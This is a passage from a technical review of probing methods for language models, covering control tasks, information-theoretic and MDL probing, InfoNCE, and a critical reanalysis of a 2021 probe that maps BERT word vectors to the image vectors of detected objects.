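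Collell and Moens suggested adding the similarities between pairs of items to the training loss. Bordes, Zablocki and colleagues (2020) did this for captions in *Incorporating Visual Semantics into Sentence Representations within a Grounded Space*. They argued against mapping a sentence to one point in the image space, because "a cat is eating" could describe many different pictures. One part of their loss rewarded a correlation between the similarities of sentences and the similarities of their pictures. Another pulled captions of the same picture closer together.

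On 5,000 photographs and 25,000 captions, neighbour overlap with the image vectors was 10.0% for the original sentence vectors, 27.1% for an ordinary mapping to the image space and 28.9% for the new method. The improvement over the ordinary mapping is small, and rewarding the correlation alone gave 21.3%. These scores suggest that the choice of loss accounts for little of the mismatch. They do not measure what a frozen text-only model encodes, because Bordes and colleagues trained the language model along with the mapping.

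### Control tasks

Neighbour overlap describes a mapping's output, but not how much of a good score comes from the mapping's own learning. Hewitt and Liang addressed this by probing ELMo, a 2018 language model that gives a word a different vector in each sentence. They used part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word in a sentence as a noun, verb or one of 43 other types.

In the control task, each distinct word had one of the 45 tags, chosen at random, and kept it wherever the word appeared. If "dog" was assigned the adverb tag, the correct answer for "dog" was "adverb" in every sentence. ELMo could not have learned these assignments from text, so the probe had to identify the word from its vector and memorize the tag. The best possible score is roughly the share of test words that also occur in the probe's training data.

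Selectivity is the score on the real task minus the score on the control task. The table gives the results for ELMo's first contextual layer, in percent.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

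The larger probes gained 0.1 percentage points on the real task and more than 20 on the control task. Their accuracy on real tags is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, since they do almost as well on meaningless tags. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced accuracy and nearly quadrupled selectivity. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is the usual way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably improve selectivity. The linear probe was the most selective, but it still scored 71.2% on the control task, so it too could memorize a great deal.

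Small probes are not always sufficient. In a harder task, the probe had to find the word on which each word depends grammatically. A network with one hidden layer reached 92.3% accuracy, compared with 89.0% for a simpler probe that multiplies pairs of vectors through a single matrix. Hewitt and Liang concluded that ELMo encodes some information about sentence structure that the simpler probe cannot extract. But the network also scored 93.0% on the control task, so its selectivity was negative.

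ELMo's two contextual layers also ranked differently by accuracy and by selectivity. The linear probe was more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). One explanation is that the first layer makes the word easier to identify, and a probe can often guess the tag from the word alone. The probe also reached 96.3% accuracy on an untrained network on top of ELMo's basic word vectors. That accuracy alone would suggest that ELMo's training had added almost nothing, but selectivity there was only 20.6 points.

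The same concern applies to retrieval. The random word vectors in the 2013 DeViSE study amount to a control task, and they did almost as well as the real ones on categories seen in training. Ilharco and colleagues later built a control for their probe by pairing each object category with pictures of a different category.

### How much information a representation can hold

Hewitt and Liang wanted to separate what a representation encodes from what the probe learns. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, replied that there is no such difference if the aim is to measure information. Let $T$ be a property, such as a word's part of speech, and $R$ the representation. The mutual information between them is

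$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R),$$

where $H(T)$ is the average uncertainty about the property in bits and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the representation and uses it perfectly. No real probe is perfect, so a probe's average error in bits, $H_q(T \mid R)$, is at least as large as $H(T \mid R)$. This gives a lower bound on the information,

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R).$$

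Pimentel and colleagues do not favour small probes, because a better probe gives a tighter lower bound on the information in a representation. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits per word. The best probe on BERT vectors reduced it to 0.23 bits, so the vectors contain at least 3.38 bits of information about a word's part of speech.

Pimentel and colleagues then proved that the true answer does not depend on the model. Let $S$ be the sentence and $f(S)$ the sequence of vectors that the model computes from it. Processing data can only lose information about a property, so $I(T;S) \ge I(T;f(S))$. If different sentences always produce different vectors, some function $f^{-1}$ recovers the sentence from the vectors, and

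$$I(T;S) \;\ge\; I(T;f(S)) \;\ge\; I(T;f^{-1}(f(S))) \;=\; I(T;S).$$

The first and last terms are equal, so all the terms are equal. The vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about the property as the sentence does.

The proof assumes that no two sentences share the same vectors. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved this for standard GPT-type models under mild conditions. With random starting weights, the probability that two different texts give the same last-token vector is zero, and ordinary training does not change this. They also compared the vectors of 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, in each of several models and found no two identical. Given the vectors at every position in one layer of GPT-2 Small, their algorithm reconstructed all 100 test texts exactly.

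Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that missing information is not why a probe fails. This is true of information about the text. In this sense, even a vector that only identifies a word contains all the information the word carries about pictures, and so does an untrained model. Mutual information therefore cannot show whether a language model has learned what lemons look like.

Pimentel and colleagues accept that a model may make information easier to extract, and they recommend that future work study ease of extraction instead. It mattered in their own experiments, which compared BERT with fastText, a set of static word vectors, in eleven languages. In theory, BERT's vectors contain at least as much information about parts of speech, because each one determines the word and hence its fastText vector. But the estimates were higher for BERT in only five languages, and in Turkish BERT's was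 0.13 bits lower, because the probes did not have enough training data to recover everything in BERT's vectors.

They also object to choosing probes by selectivity. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns the tag each word had in training, so this criterion favours probes that are bad at memorizing, even though memorization is a normal part of knowing a language. The objection is weaker for a retrieval probe, because memorized pairs are not evidence of what the model learned from text.

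### Measuring ease of extraction

A month before Pimentel and colleagues published their argument, Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, had proposed a way to measure how hard it is for a probe to predict labels from representations. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. A probe helps because a label it gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to send. Without a probe, sending one of four possible labels takes 2 bits. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, sending it takes 0.15 bits.

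Bob does not have Alice's trained probe, so the method must also count the cost of the probe. In the online version, Alice sends a first block of labels without any help. Both then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With $C$ possible labels and blocks that end at positions $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S$, the total is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 C \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right),$$

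where $\theta_i$ are the probe's weights after training on the first $t_i$ labels. The first block was 0.1% of the data, and later blocks were progressively larger. A pattern that the probe can learn from few examples gives a short code, and one that requires memorizing gives a long code. In the other version, called variational coding, Alice sends the weights themselves, with less precision for weights that matter less.

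Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment using a probe with two hidden layers. Each pair of figures in the table gives the real task first and the control task second.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kilobits) | Online code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, before any context | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

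At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the code for the random tags was much longer. Across ten probe sizes at this layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight cases, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. The variational method also removes unneeded units from the probe. At layer 0 it kept 33 and 49 units in the probe's two hidden layers for the real tags, and 214 and 137 for the random tags.

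Code length also separated trained models from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy did. In another part-of-speech test, layer 1 of ELMo had an accuracy of 97.8% and an online code length of 192 kilobits. For the same layer in a version with random weights above the word vectors, the accuracy was 95.7% and the code length was 294 kilobits.

These experiments all used grammatical or other linguistic labels. The method could in principle extend to retrieval, because a mapping trained with InfoNCE assigns a probability to each candidate, and the correct candidate can serve as the label. Unlike a single recall figure, it would show whether a mapping needs 50 pairs or 5,000 to reach a given score. It still measures ease of extraction only relative to the kind of probe and how that probe learns.

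### When selectivity ranks probes misleadingly

Control tasks rest on the assumption that the score on random labels reflects only the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found that it also depends on the representation. They compared ordinary probes with a method that adds no classifier. It places a series of learned vectors before the text, and a frozen GPT-2 produces the label as its next token. The table gives part-of-speech accuracies in percent. The last two columns are for a copy of GPT-2 with random weights.

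| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity | Real task, random weights | Control task, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Two-layer network | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear classifier | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Prompting is the worst of the three methods by selectivity, because it scores highest on the control task. Results from GPT-2 with random weights suggest the opposite. Prompting scores barely above the 12.58% that comes from always choosing the most common tag on that model, so it seems to learn very little by itself. If the control score measured only the probe's own ability, it would be similar for the pretrained and random-weight versions of GPT-2. It fell from 74.48% to 7.66% for prompting when the weights were random, and by 13 to 24 points for the other two probes.

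The random-weight comparison has a weakness too. Prompting works through every layer of the model, so random weights may prevent it from working, whereas an ordinary probe only reads the model's output vectors. Li, Cotterell and Sachan offer a similar explanation but don't settle the question. A control score from one model is therefore a poor estimate of how much the same probe can memorize from another, so researchers who compare models need to run the control on each.

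## How the 2021 probe for words in context was built

A static word vector can be used to retrieve pictures of cats but not of a particular cat, because "cat" has the same vector in every caption. *BERT* (2018) introduced a model in which each token's vector depends on the words to its left and right, so the vector for "cat" differs between "a cat asleep on a laptop" and "a cat chasing a ball". Ilharco and colleagues designed a probe to test whether such a vector matches the cat in the caption's photograph or only cats in general. They released it as a preprint in 2020 and published it in June 2021.

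*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found that a word's vector differs greatly from sentence to sentence in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. On average, the best single vector for a word explained less than 5% of the variance among its occurrences, in every layer of all three models. The vectors varied most in the upper layers, and Ilharco and colleagues used the last layer. Much of this variation has nothing to do with appearance. Words such as "the" and "of" had some of the most variable vectors, so only a comparison with images can show whether the variation for "cat" includes anything visual.

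### Pairing words with parts of photographs

The main data came from MS-COCO, a collection of 120,000 photographs with about five captions each. Ilharco and colleagues found the objects in the photographs with Faster R-CNN, a detector that draws boxes around objects and names them. They used a version that Anderson, He and colleagues (2017) had trained for *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering*. It recognises 1,600 categories and represents each box by 2,048 numbers, which are averages of the network's features inside the box.

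The pairs come from four steps.

1. Run the detector on a photograph and list the categories it finds.
2. Keep a category if its name appears in one of the photograph's captions.
3. If several boxes have that category, take the vector $v$ of the one in which the detector has most confidence.
4. Run the whole caption through the language model and keep the vectors of the tokens that make up the name. Call this sequence $\ell$.

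Each category supplies at most one pair per photograph. The procedure needs no new human labels, but it can pair a word with the wrong box. If a caption mentions a black cat next to a white one, the detector may give the white cat a higher confidence score, and the "cat" in "black cat" is then paired with the white cat's box.

The detector also learned from human descriptions. Anderson and colleagues trained it on Visual Genome, 108,000 densely labelled photographs, to predict 1,600 object names and 400 attributes, such as colours. Its vectors therefore probably separate the things that people name and describe, which makes them easier to match with words than vectors learned from pixels alone. About 51,000 of the Visual Genome photographs are also in MS-COCO. Ilharco and colleagues made their own split of MS-COCO, so the detector had probably trained on some of the photographs in their test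 sets.

The researchers randomly chose 1,400 of the 1,600 categories for training and held out the other 200, and they repeated the experiment with five such splits. Each split had a test set of 7,000 pairs from seen categories and another of 1,000 pairs from unseen ones. No test photograph or caption appeared in the training data. They chose the settings on a separate development set of 7,000 pairs, using only seen categories.

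The unseen categories can overlap with the training categories, because Anderson and colleagues did not merge labels such as "person", "man" and "guy", or singulars and plurals such as "tree" and "trees". If a random split holds out "trees", the probability that "tree" is among the training categories is 1,400/1,599, or about 88%. The categories also differ greatly in frequency. If each of the 200 unseen categories had five test pairs, a random candidate would have the right category 0.5% of the time. The actual figure was 6%, so a few common categories make up much of the test.

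### The mapping, and whether it is shallow

BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and splits words that are not in it. Ács, Kádár and Kornai (2021), in *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*, found that a multilingual version of BERT split 14.3% of English words and 67.3% of Finnish ones. Some category names, such as "fire extinguisher", are also two words long. A category name can therefore have more than one vector, but the mapping is a matrix that takes exactly one.

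Ilharco and colleagues used an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one vector at a time and updates an internal state. For token vectors $x_1, \dots, x_T$, it computes three "gates" $i_t$, $f_t$ and $o_t$, with values between 0 and 1, and a proposed update $g_t$, all from $x_t$ and the previous output $h_{t-1}$. Then

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t), \qquad \hat{v} = A h_T + b,$$

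where $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The state has 256 numbers, and the matrix $A$ and shift $b$ turn the final output into an estimate $\hat{v}$ of the 2,048-dimensional image vector.

The LSTM learns how to combine the pieces of a word, so the researcher does not have to choose a rule. That choice can greatly affect accuracy. When Ács and colleagues predicted the grammatical case of Finnish nouns, accuracy was 33.0% with the first piece of each word and 90.7% with the last. For English names of objects, a simpler rule might have worked as well. *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which averaging worked best for words with several pieces, and *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that in some models the sum of the pieces' vectors aligns well with the vector of the whole word.

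Ilharco and colleagues call the mapping shallow, and it has about as many parameters as a plain matrix. With 768-dimensional BERT vectors, the LSTM has about 1.05 million parameters and the output layer 0.53 million, a total of 1.58 million, compared with 1.57 million for the matrix. The LSTM's 256-number state also restricts the output to a small part of the image space.

But the mapping is nonlinear. For a word of one token, the LSTM takes a single step from a zero state, so its output is $h_1 = o_1 \odot \tanh(i_1 \odot g_1)$. This is in effect a network with one hidden layer of 256 units. Hewitt and Liang criticised comparable probes, describing hidden layers of a few hundred units as "needlessly high-capacity". Ilharco and colleagues varied the loss and the dataset but did not report results for a linear or smaller mapping, so their experiments do not show how much the nonlinearity contributed.

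The probe included a control task in which a random permutation assigned each category to another. For example, "cat" might be assigned to dogs and "dog" to trees. A randomly chosen image vector from the assigned category then replaced each original one. Only the control on categories seen in training shows how much the mapping can memorize, because no mapping can predict arbitrary assignments for categories absent from training.

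### The training loss

In *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) introduced InfoNCE, a loss that trains networks to distinguish the true continuation of a recording, image or text from wrong ones. They argued that squared error is a poor loss for such targets. An image may contain thousands of bits of information, while a label from 1,024 categories contains only 10, so a loss that rewards reproducing the whole target depends mostly on details that cannot be predicted from the input.

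InfoNCE only requires the true match to score higher than the alternatives. For a batch of $B$ pairs, let $s_{ij} = \hat{v}_i \cdot v_j$ be the dot product of mapped word $i$ and image vector $j$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \log \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{s_{ij}}}.$$

The fraction is the probability that the mapping assigns to the correct image, and the other images in the batch are the distractors. For example, a batch might have three pairs, with the scores shown in the middle columns.

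| Word | Sleeping cat | Running cat | Kite | Probability of the correct image | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" (sleeping) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| "cat" (running) | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.26 | 1.35 |
| "kite" | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

For the running cat, the exponentials are $e^2 = 7.39$, $e^1 = 2.72$ and $e^{-1} = 0.37$, so the correct image has a probability of 2.72/10.48 = 0.26 and the loss is −log 0.26 = 1.35. The average loss over the three words is 0.60. A mapping that gave every image the same score would have a loss of log 3 = 1.10.

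Training reduces the loss by moving each mapped vector towards its own image and away from the others in proportion to their probabilities. For the running cat, the direction of this push is

$$0.741\,v_{\text{running}} - 0.705\,v_{\text{sleeping}} - 0.035\,v_{\text{kite}}.$$

Nearly all of the correction goes to separating the two cats, because the mapping already separates cats from kites. InfoNCE therefore trains the mapping to distinguish images within a category as well as between categories. In the seen test set, a random candidate had the right category 1.2% of the time. If the training batches of 3,072 pairs had a similar mix, each word was compared with about 37 other images from its own category.

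Training took five passes through the data on a single GPU. The optimiser was Adam, a standard form of gradient descent, with the learning rate and weight decay both set to 0.0005.

### InfoNCE and mutual information

Ilharco and colleagues chose InfoNCE because of its link to mutual information, which here measures how much information a word's vectors carry about its image vector. Van den Oord and colleagues derived the link with an approximation, and Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) gave the first exact proof in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*. A shorter argument for the same result follows.

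Put the true image among $B-1$ distractors, drawn independently, and shuffle them. Let $V$ be the list and $D$ the position of the true image. Without the text, every position is equally likely, so the uncertainty about $D$ is $\log B$. The text $\ell$ reduces it by $I(D;\ell \mid V)$. This reduction cannot exceed $I(\ell;v)$, the information that the text and its image share, because the distractors are unrelated to the text. The average loss, in turn, cannot be lower than the uncertainty that remains. Together,

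$$\mathcal{L} \;\ge\; H(D \mid V, \ell) \;=\; \log B - I(D;\ell \mid V) \;\ge\; \log B - I(\ell;v),$$

and therefore

$$I(\ell;v) \;\ge\; \log B - \mathcal{L}.$$

In the example, the estimate is 1.10 − 0.60 = 0.50 nats, or 0.72 bits (a nat, the unit for natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits). The bound holds on average over many batches, and only for pairs the mapping was not trained on, because a mapping that memorized its training pairs could bring the loss close to zero.

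The loss is never negative, so the estimate can't exceed $\log B$. For a batch of 3,072, this ceiling is 8.0 nats, or 11.6 bits. Telling apart 1,400 equally common categories would take 10.5 bits, leaving about one bit for differences within a category. The real categories are far from equally common, so telling them apart takes fewer bits. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) notes that the true value probably exceeds the ceiling for data such as natural images. Other estimators face a similar limit. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester (2018) proved that no high-confidence lower bound from $N$ samples can exceed the order of $\log N$ without assumptions about the data.

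The ceiling limits the estimate but not what the mapping can learn. Van den Oord and colleagues showed that the loss is lowest when

$$\hat{v} \cdot v = \log \frac{p(v \mid \ell)}{p(v)} + c(\ell),$$

whatever the number of distractors. The ideal score measures how much more likely an image vector becomes once the text is known. The term $c(\ell)$ is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect the ranking. Because of the division by $p(v)$, an image vector that is common in the whole collection gains no advantage from that, which should help against hubs.

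A dot product with a 256-number bottleneck cannot reproduce this ideal score exactly, so the estimate also depends on the mapping. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) proposes measuring only the information that a given family of predictors can use. An encrypted message, for example, has high mutual information with the sender's plans but is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. The InfoNCE estimate is closer to usable information, which depends on the predictor as well as the representation, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out. Usable information is also more relevant to the probe, since Pimentel and colleagues had shown that the full mutual information is no greater for BERT's vectors than for the sentence itself. Ilharco and colleagues reported retrieval scores, not estimates in nats.

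### Instance recall and category recall

Let the test set contain $N$ pairs $(\ell_i, v_i)$ with categories $o_i$. The gallery consists of all $N$ image vectors. Let $T_k(i)$ be the set of the $k$ candidates $j$ with the highest dot products $\hat{v}_i \cdot v_j$. The two scores are

$$\mathrm{IR@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\, i \in T_k(i) \,\right], \qquad \mathrm{CR@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\, o_j = o_i \text{ for some } j \in T_k(i) \,\right],$$

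where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The exact match always has the right category, so CR@k is at least as high as IR@k.

Categories come from the detector's labels, so a query for "man" that retrieves a box labelled "person" counts as an error, which makes category recall stricter than it sounds. The test on unseen categories is easier because its gallery contains only those categories. The mapping therefore cannot retrieve a training category, a mistake the earlier image-labelling mappings often made.

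### How much the loss matters

Ilharco and colleagues also trained the mapping with three other losses. Squared error and negative cosine similarity only pull each mapped word towards its own image. The triplet loss, $\max(0,\; \cos(\hat{v}, v') - \cos(\hat{v}, v) + 1)$, compares the true image $v$ with a distractor $v'$. The table gives the results for BERT on unseen categories, in percent, with the standard deviation over the five splits.

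| Loss | CR@1 | IR@1 | IR@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 88.1 ± 2.4 | 12.0 ± 1.0 | 36.0 ± 0.9 |
| Triplet | 81.7 ± 3.6 | 8.4 ± 0.6 | 28.8 ± 0.9 |
| Negative cosine | 75.1 ± 6.3 | 6.9 ± 0.7 | 23.4 ± 1.3 |
| Squared error | 57.5 ± 8.7 | 3.0 ± 0.3 | 12.1 ± 1.3 |

Instance recall at 1 is four times as high with InfoNCE as with squared error. Ilharco and colleagues take this as support for their reasoning about mutual information, but that explanation is incomplete. The BERT vectors and the image vectors are the same in every row, so the information they share is the same. The mapped vectors may preserve different amounts of that information, but the amount alone does not determine recall, because multiplying every mapped vector by −1 would preserve all the information and reverse every ranking.

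Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) had raised a similar objection in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*. They trained networks on the top and bottom halves of handwritten digits, using a design that cannot lose information. The true mutual information therefore stayed constant, yet both the InfoNCE estimate and the accuracy of a digit classifier rose during training. They suggested that InfoNCE may work because it is closely related to triplet losses, which train a model to place each item closer to its match than to a distractor. The InfoNCE loss for one item can be written as

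$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq i} e^{\,s_{ij} - s_{ii}}\Big),$$

which depends only on the gaps between the correct score and the wrong ones, and gives most weight to the distractors that score highest. Retrieval depends on the same gaps.

The similarity measure may also explain part of the difference. The test ranks candidates by dot product, the measure InfoNCE trains. Squared error trains distances and the other two losses train cosines, so none of the three trains the mapping to rank candidate vectors of different lengths by dot product. The study describes no separate ranking rule for these losses, so they may have been at a disadvantage. It also gives only one set of training settings, although different losses often work best with different learning rates.

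A retrieval score is therefore a lower limit on the information a representation makes available. If the probe had been trained with squared error alone, it would have retrieved the right image for 3% of words instead of 12%, and BERT would have appeared to encode much less about particular scenes. This nine-point difference between losses is larger than the 3.3-point difference between the best and worst contextual text-only models in the study, so scores from probes trained with different losses cannot show which language model encodes more.

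## What the 2021 retrieval scores show

Ilharco and colleagues applied their probe to text-only models from 2014 to 2020, all small by later standards. GloVe, the oldest, gives each word one fixed vector. RoBERTa is a version of BERT trained on more text, ALBERT is a BERT variant that reuses the same weights in every layer, and T5 was trained to turn one piece of text into another. The table gives the results for unseen categories, in percent, with the standard deviation over five splits. The gallery holds 1,000 image vectors.

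| Text vectors | CR@1 | IR@1 | IR@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 6.0 ± 2.0 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |
| GloVe | 87.3 ± 3.5 | 5.1 ± 0.5 | 18.5 ± 1.4 |
| BERT base | 88.1 ± 2.4 | 12.0 ± 1.0 | 36.0 ± 0.9 |
| BERT large | 89.3 ± 2.4 | 11.6 ± 0.7 | 34.9 ± 2.6 |
| RoBERTa base | 90.4 ± 0.6 | 11.6 ± 0.3 | 34.4 ± 2.2 |
| RoBERTa large | 88.7 ± 3.2 | 10.9 ± 1.1 | 32.8 ± 2.5 |
| ALBERT base | 84.4 ± 2.1 | 8.7 ± 0.2 | 28.8 ± 1.6 |
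| ALBERT large | 84.2 ± 4.2 | 9.4 ± 1.0 | 28.8 ± 2.3 |
| T5 small | 87.2 ± 4.1 | 10.1 ± 0.7 | 32.9 ± 1.5 |
| T5 base | 85.3 ± 2.8 | 10.8 ± 0.8 | 33.3 ± 2.3 |
| T5 large | 87.2 ± 2.4 | 11.8 ± 0.5 | 34.7 ± 2.1 |

All the models scored far above a random ranking. BERT base did only slightly better on seen categories, with an IR@1 of 14.9% and a CR@1 of 90.4%, but the gallery there was seven times as large. On Flickr30k, a separate collection of 30,000 captioned photographs, BERT base scored 9.8% and 85.6% for unseen categories. Larger versions of a model did not reliably beat smaller ones.

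### Category recall barely separates the models

BERT base leads GloVe by 0.8 points in category recall, which is 8 queries in 1,000. The calculations in this part and the next do not appear in the study but use its published averages. If the five splits are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2.4^2 + 3.5^2}{5}} \approx 1.9 \text{ points},$$

so the lead could easily be chance. For instance recall at 1, the lead is 6.9 points and the standard error is 0.5.

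The category test is also easier than the number of held-out categories suggests. If category $c$ makes up a share $p_c$ of the test pairs, a random candidate has the right category with probability $\sum_c p_c^2$. For $m$ equally common categories, this equals $1/m$. The observed 6.0% therefore corresponds to about 1/0.06 ≈ 17 equally common categories, although 200 were held out. One standard deviation either way gives a range of roughly 12 to 25. In the seen test, the observed 1.2% corresponds to about 83 equally common categories, although there were 1,400.

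A mapping could benefit from an uneven test set by always retrieving a picture from the most common category, but it would score only between 6% and 24.5%, because that category's share must lie between $\sum_c p_c^2$ and the square root of that sum. BERT's 88.1% and GloVe's 87.3% are far higher. These scores show that the mappings carry over to nouns left out of their training, but not that BERT encodes the appearance of object categories any better than a static word vector does.

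### What one vector per noun can score

GloVe's vectors are static, so they cannot hold information about particular photographs, even though its instance recall of 5.1% is about fifty times chance. All the "cat" queries retrieve the same top image, which is the correct match for exactly one of them if it shows a cat and for none if it shows something else.

For a static vector, instance recall at 1 is the number of categories with a correct top image, divided by the number of queries. GloVe scored 5.1% on 1,000 queries, which means the top image was correct for about 51 categories. Retrieving the right kind of object fully explains this score.

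With 200 categories, a fixed vector could score at most 200/1,000, or 20%, which is more than BERT scored. The real limit is probably much lower, because many categories are missing from the test. Jiao, Hare and Prügel-Bennett (2021) note in *Language Models as Zero-shot Visual Semantic Learners* that some of the detector's 1,600 categories never occur in MS-COCO captions.

A control task in the 2020 preprint, *Probing Text Models for Common Ground with Visual Representations*, allows a rough estimate of how many categories do occur. Ilharco, Zellers and colleagues replaced the image vectors with random ones, apparently one for each category. All images in a category then have the same vector, so the mapping can match the right image only by chance, and it gets about one hit per category. On seen categories, BERT's category recall was 99.7% and its instance recall was 7.4%. Since 7.4% of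 the 7,000 seen queries is 518, about 520 of the 1,400 categories were present. If the same proportion holds for the 200 unseen categories, about 74 were present, and the limit for a fixed vector is about 7.4%.

BERT's 12.0% exceeds this limit. Caption differences unrelated to the pictures would not explain the excess, because $n$ queries that each pick at random from a category's $n$ images still get one hit on average. BERT's 120 hits are about 46 more than perfect knowledge of categories would produce, so its vectors must contain something that distinguishes one cat from another. ALBERT base, at 8.7%, is only just above the estimated limit.

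### What the control task rules out

The table compares BERT base's scores on the real task with those on the final study's control task, which permuted the categories. All figures are in percent.

| Test | Score | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen categories | CR@1 | 90.4 | 41.3 | 49.1 |
| Unseen categories | CR@1 | 88.1 | 3.0 | 85.1 |
| Seen categories | IR@1 | 14.9 | 1.6 | 13.3 |
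| Unseen categories | IR@1 | 12.0 | 0.0 | 12.0 |

The mapping can memorize a lot. On seen categories, it retrieved the arbitrarily assigned kind of object for 41.3% of queries, so a similar score with the correct assignments would have been weak evidence about what BERT encodes.

Selectivity looks much better on unseen categories, but there the control fails almost by construction. By the rule that Hewitt and Liang give for control tasks, the best possible score is chance when no test word occurs in the training data. The selectivity of 85.1 points is therefore little more than the real score with chance subtracted, and a mapping of any size would have produced a similar gap. (The control's 3.0% is below the 6.0% for a random ranking. All the queries for a noun tend to succeed or fail together, so an average over five splits is very uneven.)

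The control does rule out some errors. If the make-up of the gallery or a fault in the scoring had let any trained mapping succeed, the control would have scored well too. But several explanations survive, because they work only when words and pictures are correctly paired:

- The training data may contain a near-synonym or another form of an unseen word, such as "tree" for "trees". Under the permutation, the two go with unrelated pictures, so this shortcut disappears from the control.
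- The text vector may encode only the broad kind of object. If the test contains few animals, a mapping that places "zebra" among the animals will often retrieve a zebra.
- Words and photographs may match through typical surroundings, such as kitchens, as in the errors from the 2014 mappings.

These explanations all involve real structure that text and images share. They differ in how much of that structure concerns the appearance of the object itself.

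### The detector had learned the "unseen" categories

Anderson and colleagues trained the detector, which computed the image vectors, to name all 1,600 categories, including the 200 that Ilharco and colleagues later held out when training the mapping. *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017), an evaluation of methods for recognising unseen categories, treats training the image network as part of training the system, and concludes that the network's training data should not include any test category. By this criterion, the 2021 probe had no unseen categories. The evaluation found the same fault in standard tests, including one collection of animal photographs in which six of the ten "unseen" animals were among the 1,000 categories on which the image network had trained.

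The labels alone could not have created the match with BERT, because the detector learned categories as separate outputs, not as word vectors. But training on labels pulls the vectors of each category together and pushes them away from those of other categories. A word mapped to roughly the right region is then near a compact group of correct pictures, which raises category recall. The labels also determined what entered the gallery, so it left out objects that the detector failed to recognise.

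*Better Language Models Exhibit Higher Visual Alignment* (Ruthardt, Burghouts and colleagues, 2024) avoided most of these problems. It used DINOv2, a vision model trained on images without labels, and kept the training and test categories strictly separate. Averaged over four collections of photographs, accuracy on new categories was 14.2% with BERT-Large and 42.8% with Gemma-2, a 9-billion-parameter text model from 2024. Codes that only numbered the categories reached 4.5%, close to chance. The BERT result is far below a category recall of 88%, but the tests differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to labels. For example, two of the four collections consist entirely of bird species or aircraft types, which are hard to tell apart.

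### What context adds

To find out why BERT scored higher than GloVe, Ilharco and colleagues masked random words in the captions, leaving the object's name visible. Instance recall fell as they masked more words. When they masked everything except the object's name, BERT scored slightly worse than GloVe. This fits the calculation above, because without the rest of the caption BERT also has nearly the same vector for every "cat".

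The masking may have caused part of the fall. BERT's training hid only about 15% of the tokens, so a caption made up almost entirely of masks is unusual input. Jiao and colleagues found that an unfamiliar context can lower accuracy even when the task does not need context. They fitted a mapping using words in real captions and tested it on the phrase "A photo of a" followed by an object's name. In photographs with two objects, accuracy at matching names to objects fell by 6.9 percentage points for BERT and by 0.3 for GloVe.

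In another comparison, BERT's instance recall was clearly higher when the caption gave the object at least one adjective. These were commonly colours, such as "white" and "black", or sizes, such as "big" and "small". Ilharco and colleagues correctly conclude that context makes retrieval more accurate, but whether BERT had learned from text how white things look is a separate question.

Suppose that BERT's vector for "cat" in "a white cat" is roughly a sum of a part for the noun and a part for the adjective, $n_{\text{cat}} + a_{\text{white}}$. A linear mapping sends it to

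$$W n_{\text{cat}} + W a_{\text{white}}.$$

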